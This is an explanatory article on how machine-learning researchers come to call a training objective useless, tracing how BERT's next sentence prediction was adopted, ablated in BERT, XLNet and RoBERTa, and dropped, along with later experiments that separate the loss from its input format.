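# How AI researchers decide that a training objective is useless, and what is lost

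## What a training objective is and how it comes to be called useless

A training objective is the task on which a machine-learning model trains, together with the formula that scores its errors. A language model, which assigns probabilities to text, usually trains by predicting words hidden from it. Researchers have proposed many other tasks, used some in well-known models and later dropped them, often after comparing a few training runs. Objectives dropped this way get a reputation for being useless. "Useless" can mean at least four different things, and a few training runs are much better evidence for some of them than for others.

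### From a sentence to a score

Developers usually train language models in two stages. The first, pretraining, uses by far the most text. This text needs no labels because its own words serve as the right answers. In the second stage, fine-tuning, developers continue training the same model on a much smaller set of labelled examples, such as reviews marked positive or negative, until it suits a particular job. With today's large models, a written instruction, or prompt, often replaces fine-tuning.

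Take a sentence from Xiao and Zhu's textbook *Foundations of Large Language Models* (2025): "The early bird catches the worm." In next-word prediction the model receives "The early bird catches the" and spreads probability over every word in its vocabulary. The loss, the number that measures its error, is the negative logarithm of the probability it gave to the word that actually follows. If the model gave "worm" a probability of one half, the loss at that position is about 0.7. If it gave "worm" one chance in a hundred, the loss is about 4.6. Over a whole text the losses add up:

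loss = −[log P(word 1) + log P(word 2 | word 1) + log P(word 3 | words 1 and 2) + …]

Training adjusts the model's parameters, the millions or billions of numbers inside it, so that this sum falls.

In masked language modelling, the model receives the same sentence with gaps, "The ___ bird catches the ___", and has to recover "early" and "worm" from the words on both sides of each gap. Only the gaps count towards the loss. This was the main objective of Google's BERT model. In *BERT*, Devlin, Chang and colleagues (2018) selected 15% of the tokens (words or fragments of words) for prediction. A masked model therefore gets an error signal from only about a seventh of the tokens, whereas a next-word model gets one from every token but can use only the earlier ones to predict it.

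Many other exercises are possible. Xiao and Zhu apply fifteen to a sentence about a kitten chasing a ball, including putting shuffled words back in order and finding where a rotated document originally began. Some can serve as a model's main objective, and others as an auxiliary objective, which the model trains on alongside the main one. BERT had an auxiliary objective called next sentence prediction, in which the model predicted whether two text segments were adjacent in the source. Its total loss was the masked-word loss plus the next-sentence loss. According to *An Overview of Large Language Models for Statisticians* (2025), developers add auxiliary objectives to improve performance on specific downstream tasks, the tasks on which they evaluate a model after training.

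A benchmark is a fixed set of such tasks with agreed answers and an agreed way of scoring. Researchers need benchmarks because the loss alone can mislead. *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025), Hugging Face's account of how it built a small open model, notes that training on Wikipedia produces a lower loss than training on ordinary web pages, since encyclopedia prose is easier to predict, but the resulting model need not be more capable. The loss is even less useful for comparing two objectives. A next-word loss and a masked-word loss measure different exercises, so the smaller number does not show which objective is better. Benchmarks, however, eventually stop distinguishing between strong models because they all score near the top.

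### Two models and two scores

To find out whether a component is worth keeping, researchers run an ablation, in which they remove or change only that component, train again and compare the results. They usually present the comparison in a small table. The numbers in this one are invented.

| Model | Correct answers on a benchmark |
|---|---|
| Main objective plus auxiliary objective | 81.6% |
| Main objective only | 81.2% |

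If the benchmark has 1,000 questions, the auxiliary objective bought four extra right answers.

Tables like this have a lot of influence in the field. Abramovich and Chechik (2025) found in *AblationBench* that nearly half of all submissions from 2023 to 2025 to ICLR, a large machine-learning conference, received at least one review that mentioned ablations. They also checked 50 papers for which reviewers had requested a missing ablation, and in 41 the authors agreed and added it. Of the 230 ablations they collected from published papers, 41% removed a component and 59% modified one. This difference affects how to interpret a verdict, because removing a component tests whether it helps as a whole, while modifying it can show which version helps.

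Either kind is informative only if nothing else changed. A confound is any other change that could explain the result. Hugging Face advises changing one thing per ablation, but acknowledges that this takes care, since swapping one part can alter the size of the whole model and require compensating changes elsewhere. Auxiliary objectives add to the difficulty because they may need their own kind of input, and they use computing power that could have gone into more training on the main objective. Researchers may then be unable to match two runs on both computing power and number of training steps.

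Ablations also usually use smaller models and less data than the final training run. Hugging Face's main test model had one billion parameters and trained on 45 billion tokens, whereas the finished model, SmolLM3, had three billion and trained on 11 trillion. The team says that a change that hurts at small scale can be "confidently" ruled out at large scale, but that a change that helps needs a longer trial before anyone relies on it. They present this rule as experience, and it saves money, but it lets a single small test eliminate an idea that would have had to pass several to be adopted.

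Chance also affects the score. Every training run starts from random initial weights and usually reads its data in a random order, and a number called the seed fixes those choices. Changing only the seed often changes the score. In *Physics of Language Models* (2025), benchmark accuracy varied greatly between seeds even when the order of the data stayed fixed. *Thinking in a Low-Resource Language* (2026) describes the hidden assumption behind most two-row tables, that running the first recipe twice would return the same score.

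The obvious remedy is to repeat each run, but that takes a lot of computing time. *Synthetic Pre-pretraining Survives Scale, but Not as a Grammatical Prior* (2026) reports single runs for most of its configurations, because one group of experiments alone used about 1.07 trillion tokens. The researchers reserved repeat runs, with three seeds per approach, for the setting on which their conclusions most depended. Hugging Face ran more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3. Together with debugging, these took 161,280 hours of GPU time (GPUs are the processors that do the training), compared with 276,480 for the main run.

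A two-row table can mislead in two directions. False adoption means keeping a component that does nothing, because a lucky seed or a confound made it look good. False dismissal means rejecting a method that does help under the conditions of interest. Statistical tests do not eliminate either error. *How to avoid machine learning pitfalls* (2021) notes that some tests tend to overstate differences and others to understate them.

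A field will tend to discover that it adopted a useless component sooner than it discovers that it rejected a useful method. The useless component stays in the recipe, where it uses every later team's resources and any of those teams may ablate it. A rejected method generates no further runs, so nobody gets the evidence that would correct the mistake unless someone deliberately goes back to test it. This doesn't justify keeping everything, because no team can test every option and most changes that people try presumably deserve to be dropped.

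### Four meanings of "useless"

In its weakest sense, "useless" means that a particular test detected no effect. To claim this, a researcher needs only the comparison and an honest account of it. It is an error to conclude from such a result that there is no difference. Halsey (2025), in *Saying 'no' with confidence*, estimates that around half of scientific papers make this error with non-significant results. The counts behind such estimates come from fields like psychology, not machine learning, but machine learning researchers are at least as tempted to make the same error.

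Halsey shows the error with imaginary measurements of red deer. Suppose biologists decide beforehand that a difference in heart rate between walking and rutting is too small to matter if it is below 10 beats a minute. Two data sets can both give a non-significant result on the ordinary test, even though only one is precise enough to rule out a difference of 10 beats or more. The other leaves the question open. *Beyond "Non-Significant" Results* (Tomek, Caldwell and Eisner, 2026) therefore sorts outcomes into effects that are present and meaningful, effects that are present but negligible, and effects that the data leave unresolved. To classify an effect as negligible, researchers must name the smallest effect they would care about and then show that the data rule out anything that large in either direction, a procedure called equivalence testing.

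In the invented table, the auxiliary objective's observed gain is 0.4 percentage points. Even if the smallest gain worth having is half a point, this result isn't enough reason to drop the objective, because with one run on each side the true gain might be 1.5 points, or the objective might be doing slight damage. Only repeated runs with different seeds could narrow that range, and until someone has done them the correct entry is "unresolved".

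A stronger claim is that the method did harm as implemented. To show this, the score must fall by more than seed variation alone would explain, in a comparison without confounds. Even a solid result applies only to one implementation. Researchers using an auxiliary objective must choose how heavily to weight its loss, how hard to make its examples and where to get the wrong answers, and any of these choices can spoil a sound idea. The harm may also depend on how people use the model. Devlin and colleagues compared several ways of hiding words in BERT. Always replacing the selected word with a mask symbol, instead of sometimes leaving it alone or swapping in a random word, made almost no difference on a test of reasoning about sentence pairs after fine-tuning (84.3 against 84.2). When they froze the model and fed its internal outputs to a separate program that looked for names in text, the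 same choice lowered the score by almost a point (94.0 against 94.9), so a team that ran only the sentence-pair test would have called the extra steps pointless.

Sometimes researchers call an objective useless when it helps, but not enough to justify its cost. *Which \*BERT?* (Xia, Wu and Van Durme, 2020), a survey of models of this family, asks anyone choosing between them whether "the extra iota of performance" is worth the computing bill. To answer, they need to know the size of the gain, the full cost (including engineers' time and the added complexity of the system), and what the same money would have bought elsewhere, which people forget. In BERT's case, doubling the number of training steps from 500,000 to a million added almost one point on the sentence-pair test, so an auxiliary objective that doubled the cost of training would have had to add more than that. Comparing gains with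 costs can also justify keeping a method. Masked-word training learns slightly more slowly than next-word training because it draws on fewer words at a time, but Devlin and colleagues argued that the improvement far outweighed the slower training. These judgements go out of date whenever the price of hardware, data or the alternatives changes.

The broadest claim is that the method helps under no conditions of interest, and no single ablation comes close to establishing it. Researchers would have to specify the model sizes, amounts of data, languages, downstream tasks and ways of using the model that are of interest, then show that any benefit is too small to matter across that range. A well-supported explanation of why the method cannot help would reduce the work. Averages are especially risky because an objective designed for one kind of task may help there, but the gain may disappear when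 averaged with results from ten other tasks. Xiao and Zhu limit their claim properly when they write that removing next sentence prediction does not degrade downstream performance "if the training is scaled up". Without that condition, the claim would be much broader than the experiments behind it support.

In practice, researchers blur these meanings. One paper reports that removing a component made no visible difference, a second cites it as showing that the component does not help, and a third leaves the component out without comment. Each step is small, but nobody has run the experiments needed to show that the component is useless.

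### What a dismissal can cost

The most obvious loss is performance. If the objective did help, every later model trained without it is slightly worse, or costs slightly more to train to the same level. This loss can be zero even when researchers were wrong to dismiss the objective, because another change, such as more data, may since have provided the same benefit.

Dismissing an objective can lose knowledge even when the dismissal is correct. An objective that raises a score is evidence about what models fail to learn from plain word prediction, and one that fails is also evidence if somebody finds out why. Comparing two rows of a results table explains neither outcome. Often the verdict isn't published either. Xia and colleagues point out that leaderboard entries that miss first place may never be published, and that other groups then spend "time, money, and electricity" rediscovering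 what does not work.

The loss of untried variants is the hardest to estimate because they leave no record. The objective that researchers test is normally one member of a family, and often the first that anyone tried to define. Xia and colleagues surveyed objectives that teach a model about the order and connection of sentences. They found that later, harder versions seemed to improve language understanding, but that it was still unclear whether these were the best way to do so. If researchers had lost interest in the whole family after its first member, nobody would have built the later versions.

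Finally, the code and skills needed to use an abandoned objective are lost over time. Hugging Face advises teams to start from an established design because thousands of earlier experiments have exposed its faults and tuned its settings, while "starting fresh means rediscovering every problem yourself." An abandoned objective no longer gets that attention. Its software stops working with current tools, and the people who knew which settings mattered move to other work. Anyone who returns to it years later will be comparing a rough reconstruction with a standard method that many groups have kept improving, and the old objective may lose for that reason alone.

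## How next sentence prediction was adopted and dropped

Next sentence prediction came into wide use with BERT in October 2018. By the end of July 2019, several of BERT's best-known successors had dropped it. The evidence for dropping it was mainly three small tables of results, and the researchers who produced them did not all test the same change.

### Two segments and an extra question

Devlin and colleagues built each of BERT's training examples from two stretches of text, A and B. Half the time B was the text that followed A, and half the time it was text from a random place in the corpus. In their example, A is about a man going to a store, and B is about either the man buying a gallon of milk or penguins being flightless birds. The model had to predict whether B followed A while filling in the masked words in both.

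Devlin and colleagues called A and B "sentences", but they were typically much longer than a single sentence. Together they could fill the model's whole input of 512 tokens, although the team used inputs of 128 tokens for the first 90% of training steps to save time. Every input began with a special token, another special token separated A from B, and a marker on each token showed which segment it belonged to. The model used its internal representation of the first token to predict whether B followed A in the original text.

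BERT's training loss was the sum of the next-sentence loss and the average masked-token loss. A full-length input contains about 77 masked tokens and one next-sentence label, so a single yes-or-no prediction had the same weight as the average of 77 masked-token predictions. Devlin and colleagues reported no experiments with other weightings.

BERT's developers expected next sentence prediction to help because many downstream tasks involve two pieces of text. A question-answering system has to relate a question to a passage, and a natural language inference model has to decide whether one sentence logically follows from another. They argued that word prediction does not directly capture these relationships. Any ordinary collection of documents also shows which sentences are adjacent, so the training labels could be produced without human annotation.

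Pretraining on paired inputs also trained BERT on the separator and segment markers used at fine-tuning, when A and B could become a question and a passage. OpenAI's earlier GPT model introduced its separator and classification tokens only at fine-tuning. This advantage of BERT's comes from the input format, so it would remain if the next sentence prediction loss were removed and the pairs kept.

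The final BERT model was 97% to 98% accurate at next sentence prediction. A passage from a random place is usually about something else, so a model can presumably get most pairs right by detecting a change of subject.

### BERT's own ablation

To measure what the task contributed, Devlin and colleagues trained a second version of the smaller BERT model (110 million parameters) on predicting masked words alone. They fine-tuned both versions on five downstream tasks. The SQuAD score below is F1, which measures the overlap between the model's answer and the correct one. The other scores are percentages of correct answers.

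| Downstream task | What the model must do | Full BERT | "No NSP" | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| QNLI | Decide whether a sentence contains the answer to a question | 88.4 | 84.9 | −3.5 |
| SQuAD 1.1 | Find the answer to a question in a passage | 88.5 | 87.9 | −0.6 |
| MNLI | Decide whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither | 84.4 | 83.9 | −0.5 |
| MRPC | Decide whether two sentences from the news mean the same | 86.7 | 86.5 | −0.2 |
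| SST-2 | Judge whether a sentence from a film review is positive | 92.7 | 92.6 | −0.1 |

Devlin and colleagues concluded that removing next sentence prediction hurt performance significantly on QNLI, MNLI and SQuAD. They gave no statistical test and did not say how many runs each score in this table was based on. Their full model scores 84.4 on MNLI in this table and 84.2 in their comparison of masking methods. The two smallest changes in the table are no bigger than this 0.2-point difference between two reports of the same design.

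That leaves QNLI as most of the evidence for next sentence prediction. The large drop in its score when the objective is removed is a little puzzling, because the wrong sentences in QNLI come from the same paragraph as the right ones. A model can't reject them just by noticing a change of subject, which is the skill that next sentence prediction seems most likely to teach. MRPC also requires comparing two sentences, yet removing the objective made almost no difference to its score, so the results don't fit the simple explanation that training on sentence pairs helps with tasks that use them.

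A third model in the same experiment also lacked next sentence prediction, and it predicted words from left to right instead of filling gaps. It scored 10.1 points lower than the "No NSP" model on SQuAD and 9.0 lower on MRPC, but only 0.6 lower on QNLI. Masked-word training was therefore much more important to BERT than next sentence prediction on most of these tasks, but not on QNLI.

### The doubts of 2019

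The first well-known model to omit next sentence prediction was XLM, a multilingual model that Guillaume Lample and Alexis Conneau published in January 2019. They trained it on continuous streams of sentences instead of BERT's pairs. In July, Mandar Joshi and colleagues published SpanBERT, a version of BERT that predicts runs of adjacent words. They found that training on one continuous segment worked better on most tasks than training on two half-length segments with next sentence prediction. They suggested that the model benefited from longer context, and that unrelated text from another document had interfered with word prediction. Both explanations concern the input format, so continuous text could have worked better even if the next sentence prediction loss was harmless or useful.

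*XLNet* (Yang, Dai and colleagues, 2019) came closer to testing the loss alone. The XLNet model predicts words in a random order, each from the words that precede it in that order. Its developers kept BERT's two-segment inputs, in which the second segment sometimes comes from the same context as the first and sometimes does not. They left out the adjacency loss, then added it back in an ablation.

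| XLNet, smaller size | RACE | SQuAD 2.0 (F1) | MNLI | SST-2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without next sentence prediction | 66.66 | 80.98 | 85.63 | 93.35 |
| With next sentence prediction | 66.76 | 79.83 | 85.32 | 92.89 |
| Change from adding the task | +0.10 | −1.15 | −0.31 | −0.46 |

RACE is a set of reading-comprehension questions from English exams in China, with long passages, and SQuAD 2.0 adds questions that the passage does not answer. Yang and colleagues unexpectedly found that next sentence prediction "does not necessarily lead to an improvement in our setting", so they dropped it.

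It is not entirely clear which baseline the task should be compared with. The team trained two, one predicting about a sixth of the tokens and the other about a seventh. The layout suggests that they added the task to the first, which is the one shown here, but they do not say so explicitly. Compared with the second, the task would have raised RACE by 0.71 points and SST-2 by 0.23, and lowered SQuAD by 1.50 and MNLI by 0.52. Switching baselines changes RACE by 0.61 points and SST-2 by 0.69, more than the task changes either score in the table. The task's only clear effect is a lower SQuAD score.

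This is still the best evidence from 2019 that the adjacency loss does little when the inputs stay paired. But it comes from a model with a different main objective and a different design, so it may not transfer to BERT. Yang and colleagues could also have reported a direct test on BERT. They compared XLNet with three versions of the larger BERT, one of them without next sentence prediction, but published only the best of the three results.

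### RoBERTa's four formats

The experiment that later researchers cite most often appeared in late July 2019 in *RoBERTa* (Liu, Ott and colleagues, 2019), which set out to repeat BERT's training and find out which design choices mattered. The paper noted that Devlin and colleagues had found next sentence prediction important, and that newer papers, including XLM, XLNet and SpanBERT, had questioned this. Five of SpanBERT's six authors also wrote *RoBERTa*, so those two papers were not independent.

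Liu and colleagues trained models of BERT's smaller size on the same books and Wikipedia text, for the same million steps, with four kinds of input:

- **Paired segments, with the loss.** This was BERT's format: two segments, each of which could contain several sentences, up to 512 tokens in all.
- **Paired sentences, with the loss.** Each input held just two natural sentences. These inputs were much shorter, so the team put more of them in each batch to keep the number of tokens similar.
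- **Packed text, without the loss.** The team filled each input with consecutive sentences up to 512 tokens. On reaching the end of a document, they continued with the next one after an extra separator.
- **Single-document text, without the loss.** This format was the same except that no input crossed from one document into another. Some inputs came out short, and the team enlarged those batches to compensate.

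| Input format | Adjacency loss | SQuAD 1.1 | SQuAD 2.0 | MNLI | SST-2 | RACE |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paired segments | Yes | 90.4 | 78.7 | 84.0 | 92.9 | 64.2 |
| Paired sentences | Yes | 88.7 | 76.2 | 82.9 | 92.1 | 63.0 |
| Packed text | No | 90.4 | 79.1 | 84.7 | 92.5 | 64.8 |
| Single-document text | No | 90.6 | 79.7 | 84.7 | 92.7 | 65.6 |
| BERT as published | Yes | 88.5 | 76.3 | 84.3 | 92.8 | 64.3 |

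Liu and colleagues concluded from these scores that removing the loss "matches or slightly improves downstream task performance". Single-document text scored 0.2 to 1.4 points higher than paired segments on four of the five measures, and 0.2 points lower on SST-2.

Liu and colleagues also pointed out that training on single-document text without next sentence prediction outperformed the published BERT, but this comparison tells us little about the effect of dropping the objective. The advantage on SQuAD 1.1 was 2.1 points, and their own reproduction of BERT, which kept next sentence prediction, already had 1.9 of those points. Something else in the new training setup therefore produced most of the improvement. One candidate is sequence length, because they used full-length inputs throughout instead of starting with 128 tokens.

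### The missing row

Whenever Liu and colleagues removed the next sentence prediction loss, they also replaced the paired segments with continuous text, so the table doesn't separate the effects of the two changes.

The MNLI scores show the gap:

| | With adjacency loss | Without adjacency loss |
|---|---|---|
| Paired segments | 84.0 | not reported |
| Single-document text | not possible | 84.7 |

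The lower left cell has to stay empty, because a model can't learn to tell adjacent segments from random ones if every input is continuous. The upper right cell could have had a number in it. Without that number, all the table gives is a sum:

effect of removing the loss + effect of replacing the pairs = 0.7

Many pairs of values satisfy this equation. If the missing model had scored 84.7, removing the loss would account for the whole gain and the format would not matter. If it had scored 83.5, removing the loss would have lowered the score by half a point and continuous text would have raised it by 1.2. Devlin and colleagues reported the same half-point drop on MNLI, so their result and RoBERTa's could both be right.

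Liu and colleagues suggested that BERT's developers "may only have removed the loss term" and kept the paired inputs. Devlin and colleagues never described the inputs of their "No NSP" model. They wrote that their ablations used exactly the same pretraining data, which might mean the same pairs or only the same corpus.

One plausible reason the loss would help with paired inputs and be unnecessary elsewhere is that, in half the pairs, segment B comes from a document unrelated to segment A. B then doesn't help the model fill gaps in A, and it takes up room that more of A's document could have occupied. The adjacency loss at least trains the model to recognise when B is irrelevant. Removing the loss but keeping the pairs would leave the handicap in place and take away something that may have compensated for it, whereas removing both would eliminate the handicap. Neither paper tested this conjecture.

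Other numbers in RoBERTa's table show that input format matters a good deal. Paired segments and paired sentences both carry the adjacency loss, yet paired sentences scored lower on every measure, by 0.8 to 2.5 points. Liu and colleagues thought that the short inputs kept the model from learning long-range connections. Packed text and single-document text both lack the loss, and keeping each input within one document raised scores by 0.6 points on SQuAD 2.0 and 0.8 on RACE. Switching from paired segments to packed text, which also removed the loss, raised them slightly less, by 0.4 and 0.6. Both comparisons that change only the format found differences, but the table has no comparison that changes only the loss. Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz made that kind of comparison in *On Losses for Modern Language Models* (2020).

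Liu and colleagues also left QNLI out of their comparison of formats, although it was the task on which BERT had lost most without next sentence prediction. Their finished large model scored 94.7 on it, against 92.3 for the large BERT. XLNet scored 93.9, against 93.0 for the best of the three BERT versions, with the same data and nearly the same training recipe. A model clearly doesn't need next sentence prediction to do well on QNLI, but we can't tell from these scores whether it would have helped either model a little further.

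### Which five seeds?

Each score in RoBERTa's format table is a median over "five random initializations (seeds)". If Liu and colleagues pretrained each model five times, the scores would rest on twenty full pretraining runs and be fairly strong evidence. If they pretrained each model once and repeated only the fine-tuning, the scores would rest on four pretraining runs, one for each format.

They do not specify which they did, but the second reading is much more likely. Later in the paper they describe fine-tuning the finished RoBERTa on each task and reporting the median "over five random initializations", almost the same words. Fine-tuning also involves random initialization, because developers add a new output layer for each task and start it from random values. It also takes far less computation than pretraining. Devlin and colleagues wrote that anyone could reproduce all of BERT's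 results from the pretrained model in at most an hour on a single Cloud TPU, one of Google's specialised processors, whereas each pretraining run had taken them four days on several of these. Liu and colleagues had enough hardware to use 1,024 GPUs for a day on their large model, so they may have been able to do twenty pretraining runs. But that would have been an unusual effort, and they would probably have mentioned it.

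On this reading, the medians reduce the effect of chance in fine-tuning but not in pretraining. A gap of 0.7 between two formats would then be a gap between two individual pretrained models. The XLNet table is ambiguous in the same way, because Yang and colleagues describe their scores only as medians of five runs.

None of this makes dropping the task a mistake. Liu and colleagues wanted a good training recipe, so they could compare whole training setups. Continuous text without the loss did at least about as well as BERT's setup on these tasks, and it is simpler to prepare. That was reasonable evidence that the task was useless in the sense of "not worth using", but much weaker evidence that the adjacency loss taught BERT nothing.

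### How the verdict grew stronger

Liu and colleagues stated the claim more strongly in their conclusion than in their results. In the results section, they report that removing the loss "matches or slightly improves" performance. In the conclusion, they list the removal with longer training, bigger batches and more data as changes by which performance "can be substantially improved". The list as a whole is accurate, but a reader who sees only the conclusion could easily credit the removal of next sentence prediction with a substantial gain.

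RoBERTa's success probably did more to convince researchers that next sentence prediction was useless than the paper's table comparing input formats. The finished large model scored 90.2 on MNLI, against 86.6 for the large BERT, and matched or beat the best published results on several benchmarks. It had also trained on ten times as much text. Even in the comparison that held the data roughly constant, where it scored 89.0, it processed about three times as many training sequences as BERT. These scores therefore can't isolate the effect of dropping next sentence prediction. But developers who wanted RoBERTa's results had good reason to copy its recipe, which left the objective out. Convenience also shaped that recipe. Liu and colleagues chose packed text for the final model, even though single-document text had scored slightly higher, because single-document text led to varying batch sizes,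 which made comparison with other work harder.

Developers of models for other languages quickly adopted the conclusion. In December 2019, Wietse de Vries and colleagues released BERTje, a Dutch model. They cited the "demonstrated ineffectiveness" of next sentence prediction and replaced it with a task about sentence order. In 2023 the developers of DictaBERT, a Hebrew model, left the task out and cited RoBERTa. Liu and colleagues had tested only English models. The result may well hold for Dutch and Hebrew, and a small team can't repeat every ablation before it trains a model. Still, "demonstrated ineffectiveness" is much stronger than the original experiments support.

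The verdict also spread through teaching and casual advice. *Pre-training and Fine-tuning* (2020), a slide for a Princeton University graduate course, warned that next sentence prediction "could hurt" masked-word training and recommended SpanBERT as further reading. This hedged wording fairly summarizes SpanBERT's argument, though the harm may come from the paired inputs rather than the task. In the Hugging Face forum thread *Next sentence prediction on custom model*, msamogh asked why a BERT-style model lacked its next-sentence component. Another user answered that follow-up papers had shown the task "does not contribute much, if anything at all", and guessed that the model's developers had known of these findings and saw no need for the task. That guess may be right, but it shows how the verdict had become the default explanation for the task's absence.

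Another thread on the forum, *Pre-Train BERT (from scratch)*, began when someone wanted to train BERT both with and without next sentence prediction and asked for well-tested code that could do both in one go. This was close to the comparison missing from RoBERTa's table. Participants pointed to parts of the library that might work, but one thought the existing example scripts could handle either masked words or next sentence prediction, not both together, so the user might have to write a new script. Later in the thread, someone asked how much difference leaving out the task would make. The reply was that RoBERTa had shown that leaving it out "yields better results", although RoBERTa had reported only that this "matches or slightly improves" performance.

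### What happened to the code

Hugging Face maintains Transformers, a software library that many researchers use to train and share models. In 2019, when the library was still called pytorch-transformers, Hugging Face deleted a folder of example scripts for further training BERT on masked word prediction and next sentence prediction together.

The instructions in that folder describe a problem with the quick script, which built each example from just two sentences. BERT's developers had used much longer segments, which the instructions say they "confusingly" called sentences. With the quick script, most of a long input would be blank padding, and the model would get little practice with long text. The instructions recommend a slower method that followed BERT's procedure. Liu and colleagues' paired-sentence result suggests how much the difference can matter, since that format lost up to 2.5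 points even after they had adjusted the batch size. Someone who found next sentence prediction disappointing with the quick script could have been measuring the effect of short inputs.

The later removal of a component called DataCollatorForNextSentencePrediction from the library is easier to mistake for a judgement on the task. A data collator gathers training examples into a batch, and collators for masked-word training also choose which words to hide. In *Question on Next Sentence Prediction*, a user who wanted to train on both objectives found that the component was gone and linked to GitHub issue 9416, "Why was DataCollatorForNextSentencePrediction removed ?" The user said that a general collator for language modelling had replaced it, and was confused because that collator had a setting for the share of words to mask but none for next sentence prediction.

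The code suggests that the maintainers were simplifying the library. In Hugging Face's *Source code for transformers.data.data_collator* (2020), the general collator masks words and passes along any other labels in the dataset, which can include an adjacency label. A separate collator for sentence-order prediction remained, with a warning that it too would be removed and that users should switch to the general one. BERTje's developers had chosen sentence-order prediction as the better alternative to next sentence prediction, so the maintainers would hardly have treated the two tasks the same way if they had been removing tasks that had failed.

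Next sentence prediction remained possible. Someone replied in the thread that the user could control it through the component that prepared the dataset, where the probability of a random second segment was 0.5 by default, as in BERT. By July 2021, a user had reported in *AttributeError for Text Dataset For Next Sentence Prediction* that this component worked on some runs and failed on others, and that it displayed a warning that it would soon be replaced. The user asked whether it was still the recommended method.

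Each of these changes made next sentence prediction a little harder to run, though the maintainers may never have intended to discourage anyone from using it. Masked-word training kept its support. Hugging Face's *Data Collator* documentation for version 5.12 of the library still gives the general collator as its example of one that masks words at random.

### What recent encoders do

BERT and RoBERTa are encoders, models that turn a whole text into an internal representation for uses such as search and classification, rather than for writing new text. Developers still train encoders, but the prominent recent ones don't use next sentence prediction. Answer.AI, LightOn and their collaborators released ModernBERT in December 2024, having trained it only to predict masked words. They said that next sentence prediction added overhead without improving performance, citing RoBERTa among their evidence.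 NeoBERT, from 2025, was also trained only to predict masked words.

Developers have been more willing to change the main objective, masked language modeling. RoBERTa kept BERT's 15% masking rate, but ModernBERT raised it to 30% and NeoBERT to 20%.

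## Experiments that separate an objective from its implementation

RoBERTa's developers never trained a model on BERT's paired segments without the next-sentence loss. Stéphane Aroca-Ouellette and Frank Rudzicz did so in 2020 and found that splitting the text into pairs hurt performance, while the loss itself helped with some tasks.

### Pairs without the loss

Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz compared three models of BERT's smaller size, each trained on 10 billion tokens. All three predicted masked words. They differed as follows:

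| Model | Input | Next-sentence loss |
|---|---|---|
| Masking only | Continuous text | No |
| Split | BERT's pairs, half of them from unrelated documents | No |
| Next sentence | BERT's pairs, half of them from unrelated documents | Yes |

The gap between the top two rows measures the effect of splitting the text, and the gap between the bottom two measures the effect of the loss. The researchers tested each model throughout training on GLUE, a collection of language-understanding tasks that includes MNLI, QNLI and SST-2.

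Splitting the text clearly lowered the average score, with the biggest drops on inference tasks such as MNLI and QNLI. Adding the next-sentence loss to the split inputs improved results on those tasks, especially early in training, though the benefit later levelled off. On the remaining tasks, the loss did not help and may have hurt. The masking-only model kept improving until the end of training, while improvement slowed for both models with split inputs.

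BERT's ablation and RoBERTa's can therefore both be right, provided that Devlin and colleagues kept the pairs when they removed the loss.

The size of each effect is uncertain because Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz published curves for this comparison instead of scores and didn't report repeat runs of the split model. Their inputs were also 128 tokens long, a quarter of the length RoBERTa used. Splitting such a short input leaves very little context in each half, so splitting may do less harm to longer inputs.

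### Fourteen tasks on the same model

Next sentence prediction was one of 14 auxiliary tasks that Aroca-Ouellette and Rudzicz added, one at a time, to masked-word training. They chose tasks that work on any unlabelled text and need at most one extra layer. These are the average GLUE scores:

| Auxiliary task | What the model learns to do | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Quick Thoughts variant | Pick out the sentence that comes next from a batch of candidates | 80.3 |
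| FastSent variant | Match a sentence's representation to the words of its neighbour | 80.0 |
| TF-IDF | Predict how distinctive each word is of its document | 79.4 |
| Term frequency | Predict how often each word occurs in the rest of the document | 79.2 |
| Sentence order | Tell whether two adjacent sentences are in the right order | 79.1 |
| Adjacent sentence | Tell whether the second sentence follows, precedes or is unrelated | 79.0 |
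| *None (masking only)* | | *78.8* |
| Token corruption | Spot inserted, replaced or moved tokens | 78.7 |
| Sentence distance | Tell adjacent, same-document and unrelated sentences apart | 78.7 |
| Trigram shuffling | Restore the order of three shuffled tokens | 78.5 |
| Boundary objective | Predict a hidden token from the tokens on either side | 78.4 |
| Token length | Predict the length of each token | 78.4 |
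| Capitalization | Predict which tokens had capitals | 78.2 |
| Sentence corruption | Tell whether a sentence contains altered tokens | 78.0 |
| Next sentence | Tell whether the second sentence follows or is unrelated | 77.5 |

To estimate the noise, the researchers pretrained three of their designs five times each. The standard deviations were 0.20, 0.22 and 0.27, and they applied the largest to every experiment. They counted a score as clearly better only if it beat masking alone by two standard deviations, about 0.55 points. Only Quick Thoughts, FastSent and, narrowly, TF-IDF did. The paper's abstract nevertheless lists six tasks that outperform masking, including sentence order, which gained only 0.3.

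Even the two-deviation rule is a little lenient, because it ignores the noise in the baseline, which also comes from a single run. The difference between two single runs has a standard deviation about 1.4 times that of one run, which raises the threshold to about 0.77 and leaves only Quick Thoughts and FastSent above it.

The repeat runs confirm that next sentence prediction, with its split inputs, did harm in this setting, but they suggest that the harm was smaller than the table shows. Over five runs, masking alone averaged 78.13 and next sentence prediction averaged 77.48. The gap of 0.65 is half the 1.3 in the table. The table's 78.8 for masking alone is higher than any of the five repeats, and so is its score for the best combination of tasks. The two sets of scores may therefore come from slightly different procedures.

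Averages also hide large gains and losses on individual tasks. Training on sentence order raised the score on RTE, an inference task, from 60.6 to 66.1, and lowered it on CoLA, which tests judgements of grammar, from 51.5 to 44.1. Both tasks have few training examples and give unstable scores, but a developer who cared only about inference could still have good reason to try a training objective whose average gain is close to zero.

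The researchers then trained on masking, Quick Thoughts, sentence order and TF-IDF together, and compared six ways of combining them. Adding up all the losses at every step gave a score of 81.4. The best method, at 81.7, introduced the auxiliary tasks gradually, kept training on the earlier ones, and included the masking loss at every step. The same gradual method scored 78.4, below masking alone, when training alternated between masking and the other tasks. A team that tried only the alternating version could have concluded that these auxiliary tasks were useless.

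In the final test, the masking-only model and the model with the best combination of objectives each trained on 32 billion tokens. On GLUE's hidden test set, masking alone scored 76.1 and the combination scored 80.1. The published BERT of the same size scored 79.6 after training on 137 billion tokens. On SuperGLUE, a harder set of tasks, masking alone scored 55.7 and the combination scored 58.7.

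### Three verdicts on sentence order

Lan, Chen and colleagues (2019) introduced sentence-order prediction in *ALBERT*, a paper on a compact relative of BERT, two months after RoBERTa. They explained that BERT's task mixes two questions: whether the segments share a topic, and whether one leads coherently into the other. Topic is easier to learn, and masked-word training already teaches much of it. They therefore took two adjacent segments and swapped them half the time, so that topic no longer revealed the answer.

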